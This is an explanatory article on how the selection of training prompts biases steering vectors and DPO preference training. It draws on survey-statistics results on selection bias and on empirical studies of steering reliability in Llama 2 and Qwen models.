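# How the choice of training prompts biases steering vectors and preference training

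## What are these interventions, and where do their prompts come from?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, then adjust how it behaves, for instance so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Preference training and steering vectors are two ways to adjust a model's behavior. Preference training changes the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Steering vectors change the computation while the model runs and leave the parameters unchanged.

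Both methods learn from examples, and each example begins with a prompt, the text the model responds to. A person or a program chooses these prompts. The training set may hold three hundred prompts or two hundred thousand, but users will later ask for things that are not in it, and the mix of their requests will be different.

### Steering vectors

A language model turns each token in a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. Llama 2 7B Chat, the Meta model that Braun studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), has 32 layers, and the list at each layer holds 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Steering relies on the idea that some behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to directions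 in that space.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) describes the method that much later work follows. Each pair of prompts uses a question with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. For example, a question about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, says that the model's makers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Answer A consents and answer B declines. The positive example is the question followed by the letter A, and the negative example is the same question followed by B.

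The researchers run the model on both texts, record the activations at the answer letter, and subtract the second text's activations from the first's to get the activation difference for that prompt. Since the two texts are identical up to the last letter, the subtraction cancels most of the effect of topic and wording. Only averaging over many questions, with A and B each taking both roles, can cancel the difference between the letters themselves.

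For a training set of $N$ prompts, the average is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a_L(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are its positive and negative answers, and $a_L$ stands for the activations at layer $L$. The vector $v$ is the steering vector. One gets the same $v$ by averaging all the positive activations, averaging all the negative ones and subtracting, which is why the recipe goes by the name difference of means. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 questions for each behaviour.

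To steer the model, one adds the vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at the chosen layer, so that they become $h + \lambda v$ at every token after the user's prompt. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength. A positive value pushes towards the behaviour, a negative one pushes away from it, and a large value of either sign degrades the text. The vector is the same whatever the user has typed.

An average has a precise justification here, and the justification has a limit. Suppose one wants a single vector that carries each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner, with closeness measured by squared distance and averaged over the pairs. Write $d_i$ for the activation difference of prompt $i$ and $\bar d$ for the mean of all the $d_i$. Then

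$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert d_i - v\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar d - v\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert d_i - \bar d\rVert^2$$

The last term does not involve $v$, so the best choice is $v = \bar d$. Im and Li (2025) prove the general version in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, for any distribution of pairs whose averages are finite. They add that this vector need not be the best one for any individual prompt. The effect of a single vector does vary between prompts. The best vector also depends on which pairs were averaged, because different pairs would generally have a different mean.

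### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

Preference training teaches a language model from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which is better. If the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, one response might give workable steps and the other might discuss the history of linen instead. The label can come from a person or another language model.

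The older way to use such pairs goes through a reward model, a model that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Developers train it on preference pairs so that the better response gets the higher score. They usually assume that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

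Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The developers then use reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train the language model to write responses that score well. A penalty keeps it from becoming too different from the original model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that under this penalty the reward and the best possible language model determine each other, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. One can therefore read a reward off the language model itself, from how much more likely it makes a response than it did before training. Leaving out the term for the prompt, that reward is

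$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

and their loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is averaged over the $|\mathcal{D}|$ preference pairs in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The positive number $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference model during training, and $\sigma$ is the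 function defined above.

At the start of training the two models agree, so $s_\theta$ is zero for both responses and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the most influence on the parameter updates.

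Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction. The pair shows which response is better for that prompt, but not how often such prompts come up. Frequency enters only through $\mathcal{D}$. If a tenth of the pairs concern Python programs, so do a tenth of the terms in the average, however often users ask about Python.

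DPO is more flexible than a steering vector, because altering a model's parameters can change its manner on legal questions without changing it on recipes. But the loss doesn't specify how the model should behave on kinds of prompt missing from $\mathcal{D}$, so its behaviour there depends on how it generalises.

### From candidate pool to deployment

Steering vectors and preference training are produced through the same steps. Developers start with a candidate pool, which is all the prompts that the training set could include, and use a selection rule, human or automatic, to choose which to keep. They build the training set from the chosen prompts and use it to compute the learned change. For steering, the training set consists of contrastive examples and the learned change is a vector. For preference training, they are preference pairs and a new set of parameters. The changed model is then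 put into use, where the mix of prompts it receives is called the deployment distribution.

The reasoning model Olmo 3 Think is a useful example because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI published their data along with the model. According to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the pool for preference training consisted of prompts from an earlier training stage and two collections from the preference data of the previous Olmo generation. The developers filtered this pool down to 200,000 prompts. Of these, 40,701 came from logs of real chats, and 64,030, a little under a third, came from sources on mathematics, coding or science. For each prompt, they took the preferred response from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller.

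People give deployed chatbots a different mix of prompts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. In nearly 80% of them, people wanted practical guidance, information or help with writing, and a relatively small share were about programming. The Olmo developers had no reason to copy that mix, since they wanted a model that reasons well. But anyone who deploys such a model as a general-purpose chatbot will be applying a change learned on one mix of prompts to a different mix.

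The deployment distribution also changes over time. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, found that personal use made up around 35% of chats on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Usage had also shifted over the preceding year from conversations towards long tasks that the model carries out largely by itself. A training set that matched one month's traffic could therefore fail to match the next month's, even if it was chosen well.

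### How developers obtain prompts

The simplest way to get prompts is to write them by hand. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions, including the one about slang, from a set that people at Anthropic had written to probe particular behaviours. The candidate pool for hand-written prompts is hypothetical, consisting of everything the writers might have asked. The writers make the selection in their heads and leave no record of it, so it is hard to examine afterwards.

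Using a template produces more prompts with less work. In one of the datasets in Braun's thesis, every prompt contains the same question, whether the following statement is something the model would say, and then a different statement, such as a promise to be open about one's motives even if that hinders one's goals.

Language models can also write the questions. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 produce their question sets on refusal and hallucination. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate procedure to build SteerEval, a set of tests for steering methods. A model writes questions about a concept such as autonomy, rewrites each question so that its phrasing does not reveal the concept, and adds one answer that fits the concept and one that contradicts it. Programs check the format, and human annotators review the content. Each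 concept has 70 training questions and 30 test questions, all from the same procedure, so a good score on the test questions is little evidence of how well a method works on prompts that the procedure would never produce.

Where prompts already exist in bulk, a model or classifier can act as a judge, reading each item and deciding whether to keep it. The Olmo developers sorted their data by topic and removed or thinned out what they considered irrelevant to a text model, such as requests for images and an excess of simple greetings. In preference training, judges also decide which response to a prompt wins, without choosing the prompts themselves. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 Olmo 3 pairs for which GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses from those of a pool of 23 models.

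Another option is to rank by a score and keep the top. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers ranked whole mixes of prompts, using benchmark results from models they had already trained on those mixes. Benchmarks are standard tests of ability. They then tested the three best mixes in the new setting and kept the one that did best. Other projects score individual prompts, for instance by difficulty.

Finally, prompts can come from user traffic. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gathered a million conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their chats. This is as close to real use as most public data gets, though it covers only people who wanted free access and accepted the terms. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that the last months of a later, larger release of WildChat contain huge numbers of prompts with identical templates, for tasks like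 translation, which look like they came from programs rather than people chatting. The study therefore excluded everything from September 2024 onwards.

Most training sets combine several of these methods. A WildChat prompt is in the Olmo 3 preference data because a user agreed to share it, it passed a topic filter, and a mix with a certain share of such prompts did well on benchmarks. Projects also reuse public datasets and inherit the choices made in compiling them. For example, 32,778 of the 200,000 Olmo prompts came from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that others had compiled.

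### The question, and two neighbouring problems

Im and Li describe an idealised case in which the choice of prompts does not change the steering vector. For every prompt, the positive activations equal the negative ones plus the same constant vector. Any subset of prompts therefore has that vector as its mean difference, and a vector learned on selected prompts also fits the rest. But real activation differences vary between prompts. If the selection rule favours prompts whose differences are larger than usual, or point in a different direction, the average shifts in the same way, which is a form of selection bias. Preference training faces the related problem of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right output for each input stays the same.

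The choice of prompts can skew training even when every label is correct and the annotators are a fair sample of the public. Wrong labels are a separate problem, because a pair that marks the worse response as the better one trains the model toward the worse response, even when its prompt is typical of real use. Unrepresentative annotators are also a separate problem, since training that treats all annotators as having the same preferences tends to favour the majority's, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

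## When does a selected prompt set give a misleading result?

A steering vector is an average over the prompts that a selection rule kept, so the error from selection is the difference between that average and the average over the prompts that users will send. Survey statisticians worked out how to calculate such a difference long before language models existed. Preference training fits something more flexible than an average, so selection affects it differently, in ways that statisticians have also studied.

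### The covariance between selection and effect

Let $d(x)$ be the activation difference of prompt $x$, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that the selection rule keeps $x$. Suppose for the moment that the candidate pool has the same mix of prompts as deployment, and write $E$ for the average over that mix. In a large pool each prompt counts towards the training set in proportion to $e(x)$, so the mean of the kept prompts is $E[de]/E[e]$. Subtracting the deployment mean gives

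$$\frac{E[d\,e]}{E[e]} - E[d] = \frac{E[d\,e] - E[d]\,E[e]}{E[e]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d,e)}{E[e]}$$

Since $d$ is a vector, the formula applies to each coordinate separately. The covariance for a coordinate is positive if the rule tends to keep prompts where that coordinate is large, and negative if it tends to drop them. The denominator is the share of the pool that the rule keeps.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the same identity from which members of a population were sampled, rather than from their probabilities of being sampled. In that form it holds exactly for any sample, because both sides are the same quantity written differently. Meng describes it as a trivial variation on a result that Hartley and Ross used in 1954.

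The shift is zero when every prompt has the same activation difference, the idealised case Im and Li describe. It is also zero, apart from sampling error, when the selection rule is independent of $d$, as in random selection. Even without independence, zero covariance between selection and $d$ is enough. For example, a rule that keeps unusually large and unusually small differences in equal measure can give the right mean, even though the training set is very different from the pool.

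Some shifts are also easy to repair by adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$, which can correct the steering vector's length but not its direction. If all the activation differences point the same way and vary only in length, a rule that favours the long ones produces a longer vector with the right direction, and a smaller $\lambda$ compensates.

Collecting more prompts by the same rule does not help. Neither the covariance nor the share kept depends on how many prompts are in the pool, so a pool ten times as large gives a training set ten times as large with the same shift in its mean. Only the random noise around that shifted mean gets smaller. Meng rewrites the identity in a form that makes the cost visible. For a single coordinate,

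$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_d$$

where $f$ is the share of the pool in the sample, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of $d$ across the pool, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $d$ and being in the sample.

A tiny correlation can cause a large error when $f$ is small. Using survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated $\rho$ at about $-0.005$ for people's reports that they would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, reports from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, estimate Trump's share of the vote no better than a simple random sample of about 400. With the same correlation, 10,000 prompts kept from a pool of a million would also be no better than about 400 chosen at random. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a misleading estimate.

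Loosening the selection rule has a different effect from enlarging the pool. If a developer keeps half the pool instead of a hundredth, the square root in Meng's formula falls from about 10 to 1. The correlation will also change because the rule is different, but the error must approach zero as the fraction kept, $f$, approaches 1.

All of this measures distance from the pool's mean. If the pool differs from deployment, as a pool of exam questions would, one also has to add the gap between the pool's mean and the deployment mean. The two gaps can reinforce each other or partly cancel.

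### A pool with two types of prompt

Suppose a developer wants a vector that makes a model more open about its mistakes. In type A prompts, the user asks about mistakes directly. In type B prompts, the user makes an ordinary request and mistakes come up in passing. The developer filters for clear demonstrations of the behaviour, which keeps most of type A and hardly any of type B. The numbers below are invented, and the activation differences have two coordinates instead of thousands.

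| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deployment | 10% | 90% |
| Activation difference | (1, 0) | (0.2, 1) |
| Chance that the filter keeps a prompt | 72% | 2% |
| Share of the training set | 80% | 20% |

A pool of 10,000 prompts holds 1,000 of type A and 9,000 of type B. The filter keeps 720 and 180 of them, which is where the 80% comes from. The learned vector is therefore

$$0.8 \times (1, 0) + 0.2 \times (0.2, 1) = (0.84,\ 0.20)$$

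and the deployment mean is

$$0.1 \times (1, 0) + 0.9 \times (0.2, 1) = (0.28,\ 0.90)$$

The covariance formula gives the same gap. The filter keeps 9% of the pool, and the covariances of the two coordinates with the chance of selection are 0.0504 and $-0.063$. Dividing these by 0.09 gives shifts of 0.56 and $-0.70$.

The cosine between the learned vector and the deployment mean is about 0.51, an angle of roughly 59 degrees. The learned vector pushes towards the deployment mean with a little under half the mean's own strength, but most of its length lies in a direction that is barely needed for nine prompts in ten.

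The usual check, testing the vector on held-out prompts that passed the filter, would miss the shift. A vector's fit can be measured by its average squared distance from each prompt's own activation difference, where lower is better. On filtered prompts, the learned vector scores 0.26, the lowest possible for any single vector. On deployment prompts it scores 0.95, while the deployment mean scores 0.15. The difference of 0.80 is the squared length of the shift between the two vectors, $0.56^2 + 0.70^2$.

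In this example, a single prompt drawn at random from deployment would give a better vector, on average, than 900 filtered ones. The expected squared distance from the deployment mean is 0.15 for the single prompt and 0.80 for the filtered set. These numbers are invented and assume a severe filter. With a milder filter, the filtered set could easily do better, because the noise in a random sample of a few dozen prompts may exceed the bias of a large, slightly skewed set.

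The deployment mean is the best single vector by squared distance in activation space, but it may not be the best at changing what the model writes, which is what a developer cares about. A vector from type A could steer better, even on type B, if clear demonstrations carry less incidental content than ordinary requests do. The covariance formula gives the size of a departure from the deployment mean, but only an experiment can establish whether the departure does harm.

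### Selection on features, on outcomes and on hidden causes

The information that the selection rule uses matters for preference training. In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) describes each example with three variables: the input $x$, the label $y$, and $s$, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 otherwise. In a preference dataset, $x$ is the prompt with its two responses, and $y$ records which response is better.

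A filter that reads only $x$ satisfies

$$P(s=1 \mid x, y) = P(s=1 \mid x)$$

A topic filter, for example, changes how many tax questions are in the training set, but not which answer to each question is better. This is called covariate shift, and *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gives the standard analysis. If every prompt's chance of selection is known and nonzero, importance weighting can in principle restore the mix of prompts seen in deployment. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) collects the many versions of this method.

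A filter that also depends on $y$ is worse because it changes the apparent right answer. Suppose 70% of judges prefer response 1 to response 2, and a developer who wants clean labels asks two judges and keeps the pair only if they agree. Both choose response 1 with probability 0.49 and both choose response 2 with probability 0.09, so response 1 is preferred in 84% of the cases kept. Under the usual formula for preferences, the gap in reward between the two responses is the logarithm of the odds, so the filter exactly doubles it, from 0.85 to 1.69. The ranking of the two responses is still right, but a reward model trained on these pairs will learn mild preferences as strong ones, and collecting more data with the same filter won't correct this.

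The rule need not look at the outcome directly to have this effect. It is enough that something unrecorded influences both the selection and the outcome. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, works through the case of women's wages. An economist wants to know how wages depend on education and experience, but can observe a wage only for women who have a job. Write the wage as $Y = X\beta + U$, where $X$ holds the recorded characteristics and $U$ everything else. A woman works if a second quantity, with its own unrecorded part $V$, is above zero. If $U$ and $V$ are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then among women who work

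$$E[Y \mid X, \text{works}] = X\beta + r\,\sigma_U\, m(p)$$

Here $\sigma_U$ is the standard deviation of $U$ and $p$ is the probability that a woman with these characteristics works. The function $m(p)$ is the average of a standard normal variable over the top share $p$ of its distribution. It is close to 0 when nearly everyone works, 0.80 when half do, and 1.75 when a tenth do.

An ordinary regression on working women leaves out the last term, so anything that changes $p$ will appear to change wages. In Heckman's example, having children affects whether a woman takes a job, so a regression on women with jobs may show an effect of children on wages even if there is none. The last term disappears if $r$ is zero, and in practice it may be small. In 1967 data on American women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found that selection mattered for estimates of how much the women worked, but found little sign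 of selection in their hourly wages.

For prompts, the unrecorded cause might be the expertise of the person asking. An expert and a beginner may type the same question but want different answers. If a developer keeps only long conversations, and experts tend to have longer ones, the kept examples of that question come mostly from experts, so training teaches the model to answer everyone as if they were experts. The preferred answer to the same text then differs between the training set and deployment, so this is no longer covariate shift. Zadrozny's condition holds only if $x$ includes every variable that affects both selection and the label, and the text of a prompt often leaves such variables out.

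Heckman notes that analysts also cause selection themselves, for example by studying only families that stayed together throughout a survey. Filtering prompts for quality is the same kind of selection. Heckman also separates samples by whether the data let analysts estimate the chance of selection. A developer who has kept the rejected prompts can compare them with the accepted ones and estimate $e(x)$. For hand-written questions, the developer has to use outside knowledge or guess the chance of selection.

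Finally, some prompts have no chance of selection. In the example with two types, a filter that dropped every type B prompt would produce the vector (1, 0), and the training set would contain no evidence that (0.2, 1) existed. Reweighting cannot help, because there are no type B prompts to reweight. This is common in practice. For example, the questions that Panickssery and colleagues used all offered two lettered answers, which excluded plain requests such as asking for help with an email. How a vector or a trained model behaves on excluded prompts depends on how it generalises, and we can learn little about that from statistics on the selected set.

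### Ranking by a noisy score

Heckman's function $m(p)$ also applies to the common practice of scoring prompts and keeping the top ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a developer keeps the best tenth, the kept prompts lie on average $m(0.1) = 1.75$ standard deviations above the mean score. If a coordinate of $d$ has correlation $r$ with the score and is jointly normal with it, the coordinate's mean shifts by $r \times 1.75$ of its own standard deviations. A correlation of 0.3 therefore moves the mean by about half a standard deviation, even though the score accounts for only 9% of the coordinate's variance.

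Scores are partly noise, and that causes a separate error in what the developer believes about the chosen prompts. Let the score be $S = T + N$, where $T$ is the quality that the developer cares about and $N$ is noise, independent of $T$ and zero on average. If both are normal, then

$$E[T \mid S] = E[T] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}\,\big(S - E[S]\big)$$

When half the variance of the score is noise, the top tenth of prompts has a true advantage over the average prompt of about 0.88 standard deviations of the score, half of what it appears to have. Prompts reach the top partly because they are good and partly because their noise happened to be positive, and that noise will average about zero when they are scored again.

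This is regression to the mean. Suppose the scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The top tenth will average about 67.5, but only about 58.8 when the same prompts are independently scored again. The gap is wider for the top hundredth, which averages 76.7 at first and 63.3 on the second scoring. Stricter ranking still finds better prompts, but the developer overestimates their quality by more.

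The noise in a prompt's score comes partly from sampling. A language model computes practically the same activations every time it reads the same text, but a score that depends on the model's response will change when the model writes a different one. The judge that grades the response also adds noise, as do accidents of wording. A question may get a high score for a behaviour because of one loaded word, while a paraphrase that users would consider the same question may not.

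Noise in the scores does more harm when the score and the training signal come from the same measurement. If a developer ranks prompts by how strongly their activation differences point in some direction and then averages those same differences, the random variation that put some prompts in the top tenth becomes part of the vector. Scoring one paraphrase of each prompt and computing the vector from another would keep effects specific to the first wording out of the vector.

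### When flexibility makes the mix irrelevant

Under covariate shift, where the selection rule depends only on the input and every label is right, whether the mix of prompts matters depends on what the model can learn. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ and the model is a straight line. If the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is $y = x - 1/6$. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line is about $y = 3x - 2.17$. At $x = 2$, where the right answer is 4, the first line gives 1.83 and the second gives 3.83. A model of the form $y = a + bx + cx^2$ would recover $y = x^2$ from either set of inputs.

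Shimodaira proved the general result for models with a fixed set of parameters. If no parameter setting reproduces the true relationship between inputs and outputs, the best fit for one mix of inputs is generally wrong for another, and with plenty of data the optimal weights are the importance weights. If some setting does reproduce it, equal weights are optimal even though the mix has changed. With a moderate amount of data, the best weights lie between equal weights and importance weights.

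*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains why prompt selection can be harmless. When the model can express the true probabilities of each answer, those probabilities give the lowest possible expected loss at every input. They therefore also give the lowest weighted average of that loss over inputs, whatever the weights.

A steering vector applies the same constant to every prompt, which is equivalent to fitting a flat line to a curve. The vector therefore depends on the mix of training prompts, unless the activation difference is the same for every prompt.

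Zadrozny's experiments on the Adult dataset, census records used to predict income, show that a skewed training sample affects some kinds of model differently from others. The skewed sample made people under 30 nine times as likely to be included as older people. For logistic regression, which models the probability of each answer directly, the disadvantage of the skewed sample shrank as the training set grew. For naive Bayes, which assumes the features are unrelated once the answer is known, more data from the skewed sample raised the error rate. Support vector machines improved with more data, but the gap between the skewed and unskewed samples stayed about the same.

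By Shimodaira's result, a logistic regression fitted to data that don't follow a logistic curve would depend on the mix of inputs, as the straight line above does. Zadrozny's conclusion that selection on features leaves logistic regression unaffected in the long run, along with any other method that models $P(y \mid x)$ directly, is therefore too broad. The paper's illustration doesn't show this dependence because the answers in its artificial data come from a logistic curve, which the model can represent exactly.

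The same division applies to DPO, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that the model can express by adjusting its parameters. With unlimited data, minimising the DPO loss amounts to choosing the reward $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{*}_{x,y,y'} \,\big\|\, p^{\,r}_{x,y,y'}\big)$$

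where $p^{*}$ is the true probability that a judge prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$, $p^{\,r}$ is the probability that the reward $r$ implies, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The count $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the comparison occurs in the data. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, every term can be zero at once and the counts have no influence. Otherwise, reducing one term means increasing another, and the counts decide which comparisons the model gets right.

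An example in the paper shows how badly this can go even when every comparison reflects the true preferences. One prompt has three responses, called full, brief and vague, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The model starts by giving each a probability of one third. It has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$ for the full response, $e^{\theta}$ for the brief one and 1 for the vague one. It can therefore raise the probability of the brief response only by lowering that of the full one.

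Suppose nearly all the data compare brief with vague. Judges tend to prefer brief, so training raises $\theta$. With $\beta$ at 1, the probability of the full response, which is the best of the three, drops from 33% to about 9%. Training makes the model worse, lowering the average reward from 2 to about 1.85. If the judges have the same preferences but the three possible comparisons are equally common, $\theta$ is about $-0.43$, the probability of the full response rises to 48%, and the average reward rises to about 2.17. This example varies the mix of response pairs, not prompts, but the counts enter the formula in the same way for both.

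A large language model is much more flexible than this toy, though Gopalan and colleagues point out that it still has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) studies a family of methods ranging from straight lines to models with unlimited capacity. It proves that as the data grows, the fitted function converges to the best available approximation for the training mix. If the method can't express the true function, this differs from the best approximation for deployment, even for models with unlimited capacity. The paper also argues that extra parameters reduce this difference, because a larger model can bring both approximations closer to the truth.

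The mix of training prompts should matter less for preference training than for steering, but it should still matter because the model uses the same parameters to answer different prompts. An update that improves answers about programming also changes answers about grief, and the subject with more preference pairs has more influence on the shared parameters.

Developers also limit how much training can change a model. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable number for each of the two prompt types in the earlier example, and training penalizes the size of the change. If the penalty has the weight of $k$ examples and the loss is squared error, then $n$ examples of a type move its number by a fraction $n/(n+k)$ of the right amount. With $k = 180$, the filtered set of 720 type A prompts and 180 type B prompts moves type A 80% of the way and type B 50%. A set of 900 prompts in deployment proportions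 would move type A 33% of the way and type B 82%. The mix therefore affects how close each number gets to its right value, even though the two types share no parameters. Unlike the bias in a steering vector, this bias shrinks as the dataset grows, because both fractions approach 1.

Training time has a similar effect. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite 2019 experiments in which Byrd and Lipton weighted classes of training examples differently for a deep network. The weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded once the network had learned to separate the classes. A developer who makes only one or two passes over the preference data may well stop in the early phase, when the model has largely learned the common kinds of prompt but has barely begun to learn the rare ones.

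## How much does a steering vector depend on the prompts behind it?

To test whether the choice of prompts changes what a steered model writes, researchers have built several vectors for one behaviour from different prompts and applied a single vector to prompts unlike those used to build it.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early work on steering mostly reported the average effect over a test set. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues looked at how the effect varied from prompt to prompt. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them about a single trait such as corrigibility or an interest in science. They computed each vector as a difference of mean activations at the answer letter.

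To measure a steering vector's effect on a question, they took the model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) for the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit for the other letter. They did this with the vector scaled by seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope steerability. For example, if the difference rises from −1 at the lowest multiplier to 5 at the highest, the slope is about 2.

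A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is meant to encourage. Tan and colleagues call prompts where this happens anti-steerable, and they found that almost half the test prompts in several datasets were of this kind. The training and test questions came from the same datasets, so no selection rule had separated them. A single vector did not suit all the prompts, and some methods try to solve this problem by adapting the vector to each prompt.

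Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The answer showing the behaviour was A for half the questions and B for the other half, so the letters should have cancelled out of the average. But the models were still easier to steer towards one letter, which was B for one dataset on corrigibility and A for one on self-awareness. Such formatting details explained a large share of the variance in steerability in some datasets, but in others most of the variance remained unexplained.

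This matters for prompt selection because the average slope depends on how often each letter is right in the test set. In an invented example, the slope is 3 when the right letter is B and −1 when it is A. With the same vector and model, the average slope is 1 on a balanced test set, where half the prompts are anti-steerable, and 2.2 on a test set where B is right 80% of the time. Balancing the training set removes the letters from the average activation difference, but it does not make the model respond equally to the vector whichever letter is right.

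Tan and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompts, either as the system message (the developer's standing instruction to the model) or before the user's question. For a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, the sentence told the model either that it believed this or that it believed the opposite. In two of the four tests, they trained the vector on ordinary prompts and applied it to prompts with an added sentence. In the other two, they trained it with a system message that pushed the model one way and applied it to prompts where the user's text pushed the opposite way.

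Datasets that were easy to steer on the original prompts were mostly easy to steer on the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect on the altered prompts. Steerability fell on average, more for Qwen than for Llama, and some datasets lost far more than others.

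When two versions of a prompt led the unsteered model to similar answers, the vectors trained on them tended to point in similar directions. The rank correlation between the difference in unsteered behaviour and the cosine similarity of the vectors was −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. The difference in behaviour also gave some indication of how well steering carried over from one version to the other, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen.

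Steerability also correlated between the two models, at 0.769 on the original prompts, and Tan and colleagues conclude that it is mostly a property of the dataset. But each dataset pairs one behaviour with one set of questions, so we can't tell from this result whether corrigibility, for example, is easy to steer or whether the questions in its dataset are good training material.

### Seven templates for the same questions

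In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) kept the questions the same and varied the prompt template around them. For each of 36 of these two-choice datasets, they trained seven vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, one per template. The templates use different combinations of a prefilled answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They trained each vector on 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, using the same test format for all seven.

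The vectors differed a great deal between templates, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects were similar. Across the datasets, the vectors from every template moved the logits in the intended direction on average, and no template was consistently the best. The logits moved the wrong way on about a third of test prompts, ranging from 3% in the easiest dataset to 50% in the hardest.

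A difference in where the researchers read the activations helps explain the lowest cosines. If the template fills in the answer letter, they read the activations at that letter, when the model is predicting what follows it. If the template leaves the letter out, they read them at the end of the prompt, when the model is about to choose an answer. Cosines were at least 0.25 between vectors from templates with the letter, and at least 0.32 between vectors from templates without it. The 0.07 must therefore come from a pair with one template of each kind, which differ in where the activations were read as well as in wording.

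Braun's thesis, which extends this work, compares the templates prompt by prompt. Across datasets, the effects of different templates were closely correlated, often above 0.8. Across individual prompts the correlations were much more mixed, and for the template with five examples and no letter, many were negative. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore differ in which prompts they help and which they harm. A developer who looks only at averages would miss this difference, but some users would notice it.

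For each dataset, Braun also measured the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and the steering vector made from them. Where their directions agreed closely, steering had a larger effect and fewer prompts were anti-steerable. The relative spread in the lengths of the activation differences was similar in datasets that were easy to steer and those that were hard to steer, so disagreement in direction looks like the main problem.

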